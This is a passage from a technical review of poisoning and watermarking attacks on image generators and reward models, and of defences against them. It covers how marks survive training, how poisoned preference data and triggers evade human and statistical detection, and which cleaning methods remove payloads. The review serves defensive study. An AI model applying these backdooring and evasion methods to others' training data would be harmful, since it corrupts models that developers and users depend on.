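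| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN | 99% | 6.25 | 6.80 |
| Horses turned into zebras | CUT | 99% | 22.98 | 23.43 |

FID rose in ten of these eleven cases, which would be unlikely by chance, so the marks probably reduced quality a little. Part of the rise may come from the mark itself, since marked CelebA photographs already had an FID of 1.15 before any GAN trained on them. Yu and colleagues don't report PSNR, but they show examples in which the change becomes visible only at ten times its real strength.

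Bit accuracy understates the difference between 93% and 99%. If errors strike each bit independently, a string of $n$ bits read with accuracy $a$ carries at most

$$n\,\big(1+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a)\big)$$

bits of information. For 100 bits, that is 92 at an accuracy of 99%, 63 at 93% and only 19 at 75%.

Two older programs that hide messages in JPEG files failed, with bit accuracies of 51% and 53%. Yu and colleagues suggest that only marks made by a deep network suit the patterns a GAN's discriminator picks up. Another likely reason is that the older programs alter each image differently, which leaves the GAN no common pattern to learn.

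They also tried adding a term for the string to the GAN's loss, which requires control of the training. ProGAN on CelebA then reached 93% bit accuracy, but its FID rose to 60.28. Training on marked images with an ordinary loss gave higher bit accuracy and a lower FID. This is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found for triggers, perhaps because the added loss term was a simple, untuned baseline.

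The secrecy test used 250 marked and 250 unmarked generated images, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The investigator has no labelled examples, so they add two further marks to every image and train a classifier to separate the results from the originals. Adding one mark to each original should then move only the already marked images across the classifier's boundary. The classifier was right 50.3% of the time, and 50.4% when the investigator had the real encoder and decoder and knew most of the string. But the test classified images one at a time. An investigator with the decoder could run it on a whole collection, and finding the same string repeatedly would probably reveal the mark.

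### How faint can a mark be?

In *Securing Deep Generative Models with Universal Adversarial Signature*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reduced the payload to a single bit, marked or unmarked. They trained an encoder and a detector on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and varied the weight given to detection.

| Weight on detection | PSNR of marked photographs | FID of marked photographs | Detector accuracy |
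|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 dB | 9.33 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 42.8 dB | 3.16 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 51.4 dB | 0.52 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 54.9 dB | 0.39 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 63.0 dB | 0.06 | 99.6% |
| 0 | 67.5 dB | 0.02 | 50% |

At 63 dB, the mean squared change is about 0.03, equivalent to changing one pixel value in 30 by a single grey level. Making the mark fainter hardly weakens the payload here until the payload disappears altogether. But these accuracies were measured on marked photographs, and a mark that a detector can find in a photograph may be too faint for a generator to learn.

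For the generators, Zeng and colleagues used the 51.4 dB version, which typically changes a pixel by less than one grey level. They fine-tuned a latent diffusion model on the marked portraits, and the detector distinguished its outputs from real photographs with 100% accuracy. The model's FID was 9.20, compared with 9.70 for the unmarked model. The detector was also 100% accurate on ADM, a pixel-space diffusion model, which had an FID of 13.61, compared with 12.32 for its unmarked version. Their StyleGAN2 experiment added a loss term, so it wasn't data-only. Comparing outputs with real photographs is a weak control because it doesn't show how often the detector would flag an unmarked generator.

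Even lengthening the code from one bit to two made the mark less faint, lowering the PSNR of the marked portraits from 51.4 to 44.9 dB.

These results seem to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning failed on a logo only two grey levels from its background. The results probably differ because, to count as a success, the logo had to reappear as a recognisable shape in a believable place, while a mark can spread over the whole picture and only has to be picked up by a detector built to find it.

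### How many images need the mark?

Yu and colleagues marked every training image. Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, marked only some, and trained a pixel-space diffusion model on the mixture. Their mark is a fixed, blurred pattern $w$ that they blend into each image of a chosen group:

$$x' = \lambda w+(1-\lambda)x$$

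They chose a fixed pattern because a mark that changes from image to image would be harder to learn from a few examples. At $\lambda=0.025$ the PSNR is about 39 dB, if their error figures use the same −1 to 1 pixel scale as their images. A decoder predicts which of many possible patterns each generated image contains, and a statistical test checks whether the right pattern is linked to the right group.

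| Marked images | Share of training set | $\lambda$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CIFAR-10 aeroplanes | 10% | 0.01 | below 0.000001 |
| CelebA-HQ portraits with glasses | 4.8% | 0.025 | $2.9\times10^{-32}$ |
| A fifth of the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes | 2% | 0.025 | 0.00005 |
| All images of one CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 0.025 | below 0.000001 |
| All images of one CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 0.01 | 0.194 |

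Marking a fifth of the aeroplanes, about 1,000 images, gave a weaker signal than marking all 500 images of a CIFAR-100 class. So the share of marked images within a group of similar pictures mattered more here than their total number. Nightshade and the backpack version of the logo attack showed a similar pattern.

The failure in the last row doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the mark. At $\lambda=0.01$, the decoder identified the pattern in only 74% of marked CIFAR-100 test images, and only about 128 of the 12,800 generated images would have belonged to the marked class.

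When Ditria and Drummond gave each CIFAR-10 class its own pattern, the classes with the best FID also had the strongest marks. Better generators may therefore copy marks more faithfully. Mohus and colleagues' results suggested the same for planted correlations.

An independent benchmark also tested partial marking, but its results are hard to use. In *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on sets in which 20% to 100% of the images carried one of four published marks. Detection of the DiffusionShield mark stayed close to 100% throughout. In one setting, detection of the DIAGNOSIS mark was only 20% when every image was marked but 70% when 80% were marked, so chance probably played a large part. Each run used just ten training images. The benchmark also gives no detection rates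 for models fine-tuned on clean images, so even a rate of 100% is hard to interpret.

The benchmark's results for utility are also less favourable. In one test on Pokémon drawings, FID rose from 127 with clean images to between 201 and 304 with marked ones. The absolute values mean little with only 250 outputs per dataset, but the gap is large.

### Getting past the encoder

A mark also has to survive the encoder to reach a latent diffusion model. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested several marks that generators put on their own output. The marks did not carry over to latent diffusion models trained on that output, because either the encoder or the noise added in training erased them. Marks did carry over to models that worked on pixels.

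This isn't true of every mark. *BitMark* (2025) describes a mark that the image generator Infinity-2B adds as it creates an image. The mark was still detectable after Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fully fine-tuned on the marked images, despite the encoding and the noise.

The strongest recent results for latent models come from a mark made of broad, soft shapes. Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, choose one secret picture, the canary, and mix a little of it into every image of a collection. If $X$ and $V$ are the Fourier transforms of an image and the canary, which split each into coarse and fine patterns, the marked image has the transform

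$$\hat X = X+\alpha M\,(V-X)$$

$M$ is close to 1 for coarse patterns and falls towards 0 for fine ones, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. This is almost the same as Ditria and Drummond's blend, except that its strength is concentrated in the coarse patterns. An encoder that discards fine, imperceptible detail should preserve such a mark. When Ho and colleagues put the same amount of change into medium or fine patterns, Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned it less reliably.

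Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on five image collections, including medical scans, satellite images and fashion photographs. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of images from unmarked models, the detector found the mark in 92.4% of outputs on average. The marked images had an SSIM of 0.989 and an LPIPS of 0.022 against the originals, and the generators' average FID rose by only 0.05.

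The results varied more under harder conditions. Ho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 on Pokémon drawings, in some cases after altering, regenerating or recaptioning the images. The detection rate averaged 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate. It was lowest, at 65.9%, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 when the images had undergone the kind of routine changes developers use to vary their training data.

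### How often does the test accuse an innocent developer?

An owner who accuses a developer needs a low false-positive rate, which an attacker can ignore. For bit strings, the usual calculation treats each bit from an unmarked image as the toss of a fair coin. The chance of matching at least $k$ of $n$ bits is then

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.5^{\,n}$$

The probability of matching at least 75 of 100 bits by chance is 0.00000028. This figure assumes that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains. The assumption fails if the decoder tends to output some bit values or patterns more often than others.

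In *HMARK*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide a stricter check. Their mark shifts the deepest layer of a diffusion model's network by the same amount for every image, which can make a face look slightly older or change its make-up. They fine-tuned a pixel-space diffusion model on 10,000 marked portraits and detected the mark in all of its outputs. The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of images from the original model, and 6.07% after the model was fine-tuned on the same portraits without the mark. The decoder read only 30% of the secret bits correctly from those clean fine-tuned outputs. Random guessing would give 50%, so its errors were probably not random.

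Li and colleagues also varied the length of the string. The last column uses the formula for useful bits given earlier.

| String length | LPIPS of marked images | Bit accuracy in outputs | Useful bits per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.051 | 95.1% | 5.7 |
| 16 | 0.061 | 93.7% | 10.6 |
| 32 | 0.047 | 68.7% | 3.3 |

The images were altered by a similar amount each time, so the longest string delivered the least information. An owner who wants a larger payload without a more visible mark soon reaches a limit. The number of images mattered less. Detection worked about as well with 1,000 marked portraits as with 10,000, though in both cases the model trained only on marked portraits.

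Owners can reduce chance errors by testing many outputs. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for generators trained on partly marked data. It counts how many sampled outputs contain the mark and tests whether the rate is too high for a clean model. Suppose 1% of a clean model's outputs are false alarms. Among 1,000 outputs, the owner would expect 10 false alarms, and 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The owner can therefore often detect a mark that raises the rate to 2%.

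If an innocent model's true rate is 2% rather than the assumed 1%, testing more of its images only makes a false accusation more likely. Ho and colleagues ran into a related problem when they fixed a threshold in advance and judged each model by 30 images. Accuracy averaged 94.8% but fell to 58.5% (guessing would give 50%) for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the routine image changes. The fixed threshold was probably the main problem, because the detector could still separate many of the individual images in that case.

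### What an attacker can't copy

Most of these owners marked every image the generator trained on, which an attacker who adds a few images to someone else's dataset can't do. Ditria and Drummond come closest to the attacker's situation, but even they got their best results when they marked a whole group of similar pictures.

A more basic difference is that an owner's payload is meant to be invisible, even in the generator's outputs. The mark can pass from training images to outputs without becoming visible, and it barely affects FID because the outputs hardly change. The owner also has a decoder that can combine weak evidence from thousands of outputs, whereas a logo must be visible in a single advertisement to reach the person looking at it.

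The comparison holds better for an attacker whose target is another machine. Ditria and Drummond's generator reproduced the link between a faint pattern and a class of objects, so a classifier trained on its outputs might learn to identify the class by that pattern. Aiken and colleagues got this effect, but they used a visible magenta square and controlled the generator's training. None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could do the same with only an invisible mark in the training images.

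## Can human inspectors and statistical checks find the poisoned images?

Data owners can find their own invisible marks because they have the decoder that reads them. A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset has no decoder and usually doesn't know what the payload is, so they can only look at the images or search them for statistical oddities.

### What do people notice?

Participants in Jang and colleagues' study rarely rejected images with a planted logo, and they rejected untouched originals about as often. Two other studies tested alterations meant to be invisible, but neither poisoned a generator's ordinary training images.

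*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes InvLBA, an attack on classifiers trained partly on generated images. A developer with few photographs can use Stable Diffusion to generate variations of them. The attacker shifts the latents of some variations partway through denoising. The labels stay correct, and the classifier learns to associate the shift with one class. Across six datasets, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to an average of 72% of test images that carried the trigger.

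Xiang and colleagues showed 20 participants groups of five images and asked them to pick the poisoned one in each group. Guessing would give a wrong answer 80% of the time. Although the participants had been told what triggers typically look like, they chose wrongly in 80.78% of groups from CIFAR-10, 80.43% from ImageNet and 79.45% from a collection of car photographs. Each dataset supplied 200 groups. If every participant judged all 200, there were 4,000 choices per dataset, and chance alone could move the error rate by about 1.2 points either way. All three results are therefore consistent with guessing.

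This is a demanding test of stealth, because participants knew that every group contained a poisoned image. But Xiang and colleagues argue that generated images hide triggers unusually well because they already contain artefacts, so people might do better with photographs. The study also does not show whether a generator, rather than a classifier, would learn such a faint signal.

*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) poisons a later stage of a text-to-image model's training. After the main training, developers often show people two images for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the generator accordingly. Many first train a reward model, a network that predicts these preferences. The attacker submits pairs of a good image and a worse one, and alters the good one by feature matching. To a person it still shows, say, a bowl of fruit, but a frozen image encoder gives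 it features like those of a strawberry picture. People prefer it because it is the better picture, so the developer unknowingly rewards images with strawberry features.

The revised version of the paper limits the alteration to 8 of 255 levels per pixel. The altered images had a PSNR of 35.4 or 36.0 dB, depending on which generator made them, and an SSIM of about 0.90. The PSNR mostly reflects the limit, since random changes of up to 8 levels already give about 34.8 dB. The LPIPS was less favorable, at 0.22 to 0.23. If both papers computed it the same way, that is over three times the limit used in Nightshade.

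Duan and colleagues also ran a blind study with 120 image pairs in each of two conditions and three annotators per pair. The better image in each pair carried the hidden alteration in one condition, while in the other it openly showed the attacker's concept and had no hidden alteration.

| Result | Hidden alteration | Concept shown openly |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the worse image | 91.67% | 70.83% |
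| Flagged as anomalous | 0.83% | 0% |
| Range of flags among individual annotators | 0.83–7.5% | 0–5% |

The 0.83% is one pair out of 120, apparently by majority vote, since individual annotators flagged as many as nine pairs. But they also flagged up to six pairs with no hidden alteration, so some of the nine may have been false alarms. With a sample this small, the true majority rate could be as high as about 4.6%. Duan and colleagues describe the evidence as direct but limited.

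In both studies, people judged one small group of images at a time. InvLBA gives every poisoned image the same latent shift, so software that compares thousands of images might find a pattern that people couldn't see in a group of five.

### What do statistical checks look for?

Spectral signatures are a common check of this kind. The defender passes every image through a neural network and records its features $f_i$, subtracts the average $\mu$, and finds the direction $v_1$ along which the features vary most. Each image then gets a score for how far it lies from the average along that direction:

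$$s_i = |(f_i-\mu)\cdot v_1|$$

The images with the highest scores are the suspects. "Spectral" refers to the matrix calculation that finds $v_1$, not to frequencies in the picture.

The check works only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in the data. In the toy example for FID, shifting 2% of the images by 10 units raised the variance of a feature from 1 to 2.96. If clean images have a variance of 5 in some other direction, perhaps because some are indoor scenes and others landscapes, then $v_1$ will follow that difference and the check will flag images with unusual scenery. The poison would have to shift the features by more than 14 units to cause more variance than the scenery does.

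Spectral signatures therefore suit a strong payload that pushes all the poisoned images in the same direction. They work better when the defender can check one label at a time, because images with the same label vary less and a mislabelled picture stands out. This isn't possible with a collection of unlabelled portraits. The method also assumes that poisoned images have wrong labels. Duan and colleagues didn't use it because their poisoned images have plausible ones.

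Activation clustering fails if the network responds to poisoned and clean images in much the same way, which is probably why it failed against Ding and colleagues' traffic lights. It should work well on Pan and colleagues' garbage trucks, where nearly half of the images with the garbage truck caption showed something else.

Both methods depend on which network supplies the features. A developer can choose any trained network, but an image altered to fool one encoder may produce quite normal features in another. The victim's own encoder gives the best chance of detecting feature matching.

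Frequency analysis compares the Fourier transforms of suspect and clean images. It should work well on a fixed, faint pattern, because averaging many images reduces their differences and keeps what they share. Averaging 50,000 images reduces the random variation by a factor of about 224, the square root of 50,000. If 2% of the images carry the pattern, averaging also weakens the pattern by a factor of 50, so it stands out about 4.5 times as clearly as it would in a single poisoned image.

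That calculation assumes the pattern is in the same position in every image. A logo that appears on a rucksack in one picture and a mug in the next would mostly average out. Compression and resizing also change fine patterns, so a difference in frequencies between two sets of files may only show that they were compressed or resized differently.

In the Nightshade experiments, filtering by caption-image agreement caught most of the openly mislabelled pairs but fewer than half of the camouflaged ones. This filter can't find a planted logo if the caption describes the rest of the scene correctly. The equivalent check for preference data is to ask new people to compare the images. That wouldn't help against BadReward, because annotators who didn't know about the attack preferred the altered images.

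A near-neighbour search in latent space looks for images with almost the same latent. If two such images look different, at least one of them probably hides something. Those that look alike are ordinary duplicates, though duplicates can also be a sign of poisoning. A set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs, which software can manage. But the search works only if two images hide the same picture, or if the defender has a list of pictures that an attacker might want to hide. Nightshade could escape it if each poisoned dog image hides a different cat image.

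None of these five checks would find Mohus and colleagues' swapped photographs, except any duplicates, because the payload is how often labelled features occur together.

Duan and colleagues tested six detectors that don't need labels to be wrong. Two of them use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features $g$ lie from the clean average, relative to the natural spread in each direction:

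$$\sqrt{(g-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(g-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean features, the same quantities that FID uses. Another two use Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and treats an image as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The last two use a reward model trained on clean data, on the assumption that it will give altered images low scores because their features contain something that isn't in the prompt.

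| What the detector examines | Method | Poison found at 1% false alarms | Poison found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the preferred image | Mahalanobis distance | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Features of the preferred image | Isolation Forest | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Isolation Forest | 0.0% | 1.1% |
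| Score of the preferred image | Reward model | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two scores | Reward model | 1.1% | 4.5% |

A detector that flagged pairs at random would find 1% and 5% of the poisoned pairs. Isolation Forest did worse than that, so by its measure the poisoned images were more ordinary than the clean ones. Even the best result may be too optimistic, because the poisoned images came from one generator and the clean ones from 18. Duan and colleagues warn that the detector may partly have been detecting the generator instead of the poison.

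### Decoding disguised images

For disguised images, Lu and colleagues propose a more specific, two-step test. Someone who suspects that a training set hides a particular picture encodes every training image, then flags as suspects those whose latents are close enough to that picture's latent for a disguise to work.

Two unrelated images could in principle have similar latents by chance, so the investigator then runs each suspect through the encoder and the decoder. The output normally looks much like the input, but for a disguised image it looks like the hidden picture. When Lu and colleagues did this, the letter, the sunflowers and the *Starry Night* style all appeared.

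The search by encoded similarity alone found every disguise and raised no false alarms, but it requires the hidden picture. A copyright owner has that picture, while a developer checking a dataset usually doesn't. The developer can still run every image through the encoder and decoder, measure how much it changes, and flag those that change most. Lu and colleagues tested this on their disguises and 100 ordinary photographs. The ordinary photographs had an average reconstruction error of 0.066.

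| Hidden content | Average error of the disguises | Threshold | Ordinary photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter "A" | 0.086 | 0.070 | 42 of 100 |
| *Sunflowers* | 0.163 | 0.141 | 2 of 100 |
| *Starry Night* style | 0.267 | 0.251 | 0 of 100 |

The letter is hard to find because it changes only a small part of the picture. The thresholds also favour the defender. Lu and colleagues set each one at the lowest error among the three or four disguises being tested, which guarantees that the test catches them all. A developer who doesn't know what is hidden has to choose a threshold without knowing those errors, and would have to use a single threshold for both letters and paintings.

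The test is hard to evade because a latent diffusion model uses the same decoder to produce its pictures. A model that learns to reproduce a disguise's latent will draw whatever that latent decodes to, whether sunflowers or a harmless house. Lu and colleagues tried to evade their own test by adding a term to the objective that made each disguise resemble its decoded version. The decoded images no longer showed the letter, but textual inversion couldn't learn the letter either. They tried this only with the letter and suggest the question may need more study.

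So the property that carries this payload also gives it away, at least to a defender who uses the victim's encoder.

### VagueGAN's claim of stealth

Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, make the unusually strong claim that poisoned images can escape detection and make a generator's output look better. They add a third network, PoisonerNet, to a GAN that takes an image as part of its input. In 30% of training steps, PoisonerNet alters that image by up to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 10 of 255 grey levels. They then pass the GAN's output to Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the model follow the outlines of a given picture.

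Faisal and Jhuma tested detectability by computing spectral signatures from the discriminator's features and flagging the top 10% of samples. Of the flagged samples, 30.0% were poisoned (precision 0.300), and the check caught 10.5% of all poisoned samples (recall 0.105). F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.156. This was no better than guessing, since flagging a random 10% of samples at a 30% poison rate would give a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.15. The 10% cut-off explains some of the low recall, because even a perfect detector could find at most a third of the poisoned samples under that limit.

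These figures don't show that the images are stealthy. The paper's setup section lists CelebA, CIFAR-10 and several poison rates, but the results describe training on a single source image and give one set of figures. Every clean sample is therefore the same picture, so comparing the files would reveal all the altered ones. Faisal and Jhuma also collected the features while the discriminator was still training, so the direction of greatest variation may well reflect how the discriminator changed over 1,500 epochs. If so, the check had little chance of finding the poison.

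The evidence for a payload is weaker still. In a test they devised themselves, Faisal and Jhuma put a small square in the corner of the input and measured how much the same corner of the output changed. The average change was 0.0236, or about 3 grey levels if the scale is the same. An unpoisoned generator that takes an image as input may also pass on some of the square, and there is no figure from a clean GAN for comparison. The paper's training procedure doesn't use the square, and PoisonerNet's loss has no term for a hidden output, so it is hard to see how the generator would have learned to respond to this trigger.

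The claim about better-looking output rests on three sets of example pictures, without FID or viewer ratings. The comparison is also unfair because the outlines for the clean pictures came from the Canny edge detector, while those for the poisoned pictures came from the Laplacian, which picks up finer detail. Since ControlNet follows the outlines, this difference alone could explain the sharper results.

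In Faisal and Jhuma's setup, the attacker trains the GAN and PoisonerNet together, so even a convincing backdoor would not have shown that altered images can implant one in someone else's generator.

### What should a defender measure?

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate and the poison rate. If a detector finds a share $t$ of the poisoned images and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then at a poison rate $p$ the share of flagged images that are really poisoned is

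$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a developer has 50,000 images, of which 1,000 are poisoned. The table applies the rates of Duan and colleagues' best detector to this set and, for comparison, those of a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of the poisoned images.

| Detector | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned | Poisoned images left |
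|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best real one, 1% false alarms | 64 | 490 | 11.6% | 936 |
| Best real one, 5% false alarms | 238 | 2,450 | 8.9% | 762 |
| Imaginary one, 1% false alarms | 900 | 490 | 64.7% | 100 |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the developer would throw away 554 images and lower the poison rate from 2% to 1.89%. Having people check the 554 wouldn't help much if they overlook alterations as often as the annotators did. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the detector would have to flag poisoned images at 49 times the rate of clean ones, or 499 times if the attacker used only 100 poisoned images.

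Tests on small samples can't establish such low false-alarm rates. Lu and colleagues found no false alarms among 100 photographs for the *Starry Night* style, but the true rate could still be 3%. At that rate, 49,000 clean images would produce 1,470 false alarms, more than the number of poisoned images. With decoding, though, a person can check whether a different picture has appeared in each flagged result, so false alarms take time to review but don't require discarding clean images.

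A weak detector may still show that something is wrong with the set as a whole. At the 5% setting, it would flag about 2,500 images in a clean set of 50,000, with a standard deviation of 49. In the poisoned set it would flag 2,688, nearly four standard deviations too many. But the developer needs a large set of trusted images to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. With 5,000 trusted images, the uncertainty in the rate alone is about 154 images in 50,000, and the excess of 188 no longer stands out. With 50,000, the excess would be about 2.7 standard deviations. The trusted images must also come from the same mixture of sources as the suspect ones, as with counts of feature pairs.

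Developers also need to test the finished generator for particular payloads, because tests on ordinary prompts can miss them. Duan and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion XL's FID before and after the poisoned preference training, using 1,920 Flux images as the reference set. FID improved from 51.3 to 49.0 on ordinary prompts, probably because the clean preference data also contained many Flux images. It worsened from 58.5 to 70.8 on prompts with the attacker's trigger words.

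The trigger words in this attack were everyday ones such as "old", "CEO" and "fruit", so a developer could check for it by generating many pictures of common subjects and counting what appears in them. In one version of the attack, the share of pictures of old people that showed glasses rose from 27% to 97%. Because some pictures showed glasses before the attack, the developer would need a trustworthy baseline for comparison.

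Standard safety filters catch only some payloads. Duan and colleagues tested two on the outputs of poisoned models. One, Q16, blocked 149 of 159 pictures containing blood, but rejected three-quarters of all the traffic-accident pictures. For the five other payloads, which included strawberries, glasses and bald CEOs, neither filter reduced how often the payload appeared by more than 2.73 percentage points.

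## Does cleaning the images remove the payload, and what does it cost?

A developer who can't tell which images are poisoned can process all of them before training to try to destroy any hidden payload. At a poison rate of 2%, 49 of every 50 images are already clean, so most of the damage is to clean images. If the processing is too gentle, the payload survives, and if it is too strong, it blurs or redraws the images the generator is supposed to learn from.

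### What each method does to a faint signal

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each as a sum of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for most of the fine patterns. If an attacker changes every pixel by 16 grey levels, up or down at random, the change has a typical strength of 16 in every pattern. At a quality setting of 25 out of 100, the usual step for the finest pattern is about 200, so any strength below about 100 becomes zero. For the coarsest patterns the step is about 20 to 30, so part of the change gets through. The outline of a dog or a logo survives because its strengths are in the hundreds.

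Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. If an attacker makes one pixel 8 levels brighter and the next one 8 levels darker, halving the width of the image cancels the change. A large logo keeps its contrast and gets smaller. Resizing also removes real fine detail, such as fur or small print.

Adding noise masks a hidden signal without removing it. This should work best against feature matching, because the attacker computes each change for one exact image and the noise alters that image before it reaches the encoder. It works less well against a pattern that all the poisoned images share, because the noise averages out over many images and leaves the pattern behind. The generator may also learn to reproduce the noise.

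Regeneration adds noise to an image, then removes it with a trained diffusion model. The model replaces the detail destroyed by the noise with what usually appears in pictures, which rarely includes a faint artificial pattern. Adding more noise erases more of the payload but also more of the original picture.

None of these methods targets ordinary content. A portrait of a man with high cheekbones still shows both features after compression. As long as the features in each image stay recognisable, the correlation that Mohus and colleagues planted is exactly as strong as before.

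### When and where the poison acts

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, compared several cleaning methods on photographs altered to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from learning the object in them. They used textual inversion, which trains only the vector for a new word. Five of their six poisons target the diffusion model. The sixth, the encoder attack, uses a form of feature matching to move each photograph's latent towards that of an unrelated, high-contrast picture. All six change a pixel by at most 16 levels, which allows a PSNR as low as 24 dB.

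To find out when and where the poison acts, Styborski and colleagues swapped the new word's vector for random ones and recorded how the network's noise prediction changed. When the word had been trained on clean photographs, the prediction changed mainly around the object. Training on poisoned photographs spread the change across the whole picture, mostly at noise levels below about 600 of 1,000.

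The training loss explains why the word's vector is learned mostly at low to middle noise levels. When an image contains almost no noise, the network can't determine which noise was added, so its best prediction is zero whatever the word. When the image is almost pure noise, the network only has to copy its input. Training therefore changes the word's vector little in either case. Poisons that attack the diffusion model use the same loss, so they also concentrate at low to middle levels.

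The changes spread across the picture because the attacker's objective adds up the error over all positions, while the limit applies to each pixel separately. The attacker loses nothing by altering every pixel. The error decreased mainly on the object in clean training, but by the same proportion inside and outside the object in poisoned training.

Styborski and colleagues used these findings to build a defence called Safe-Zone Training (SZT). It compresses the photographs to JPEG quality 25, trains only at noise levels of 500 and above, and counts errors only on the object and a narrow margin around it.

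### What cleaning costs

The table shows results on CustomConcept101, a collection of photographs for testing how well models learn new subjects. The similarity score compares the DINOv2 features of the generated pictures with those of the clean photographs, and higher is better. The FID values are useful only for comparing rows, because each is computed from 120 generated pictures and a small set of photographs. Regen and PDMPure are regeneration methods, and AdvClean is a published program for removing adversarial noise.

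| Treatment | Similarity, average of six poisons | Similarity, encoder attack | Similarity, clean photographs | FID, average of six poisons | FID, clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 365 | 251 |
| Regen | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 374 | 255 |
| PDMPure | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 361 | 356 |
| AdvClean | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 342 | 256 |
| JPEG | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 286 | 257 |
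| Noise levels from 600 only | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 354 | 235 |
| Errors on the object only | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 299 | 250 |
| JPEG and noise levels from 600 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 263 | 246 |
| SZT | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 252 | 245 |

The columns for clean photographs show how much damage each cleaning method does on its own. JPEG compression recovered well over half of the similarity lost to poisoning and lowered the similarity score for clean photographs by only 0.01. PDMPure gave almost the same score whether the photographs were poisoned or clean, so it probably removed most of the poison, but it damaged the object so badly that the result was hardly better than leaving the poison in. Regen didn't harm clean photographs, but on average it didn't improve the results for poisoned ones.

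Restricting the noise levels helped against the two poisons that raise the model's loss most directly (similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.25 and 0.23), but made the results worse for three others. On its own, the restriction did almost nothing against the encoder attack, which changes the latent itself, probably including coarse structure that remains under heavy noise. After JPEG compression had disturbed the match between the latents, the restriction raised the similarity from 0.33 to 0.44.

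With SZT, the model learned as well from poisoned photographs as it normally does from clean ones. This result is strong, but the setting is favourable. The developer has to know which object matters in each picture, and the frozen model can already draw fine detail. A generator trained from scratch learns fine detail at the light noise levels that SZT skips, so its image quality could suffer much more.

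Styborski and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights in the diffusion network. On a second collection, which had ten objects, SZT raised the average similarity from 0.27 to 0.37 for poisoned photographs and from 0.35 to 0.44 for clean ones, so some effect of the poison remained.

The attackers in these tests didn't know about SZT and didn't try to withstand it. Most of the poisons were also meant only to prevent learning. Removing them shows that a model can learn the right object again, but it doesn't show that the model has learned nothing the attacker wanted.

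### When cleaning makes things worse

The same poisons, made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, had little effect on Stable Diffusion XL. Average similarity on the ten objects was 0.33 with poison and 0.35 without. JPEG compression lowered both to 0.22 and raised FID on clean photographs from 325 to 374. Compressing every image as a precaution would therefore have done far more damage than the poison. Styborski and colleagues don't know why the poisons transferred so badly. Nightshade did transfer to this model, so developers can't assume that other poisons will fail to.

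Regen unexpectedly made the photographs from the encoder attack more harmful to Stable Diffusion XL. They were nearly harmless before cleaning, with a similarity of 0.30, but afterward similarity fell to 0.16 and FID rose from 337 to 421. The same treatment lowered similarity by only 0.02 for unpoisoned photographs.

The likely reason is that Regen used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model the attacker had targeted. Its encoder turns the poisoned photograph into a latent close to the attacker's picture, and its decoder turns that latent into pixels. The attacker's picture, previously hidden from Stable Diffusion XL, would then be visible in the image. Lu and colleagues use the same effect to expose disguised images. This explanation also fits the encoder attack's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where Regen alone left similarity at 0.09 but compressing the photographs first brought it to 0.29.

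These averages cover only ten objects, and Styborski and colleagues don't discuss this case. Still, it is a good reason to regenerate images with a model whose encoder differs from the one an attacker probably used, and to inspect the results before training on them.

### LightShed and the durability of Nightshade

General-purpose cleaning doesn't require knowing how the attacker altered the images, but *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) starts with that knowledge. Anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze and run them on clean pictures to get as many matched pairs of clean and altered images as they like.

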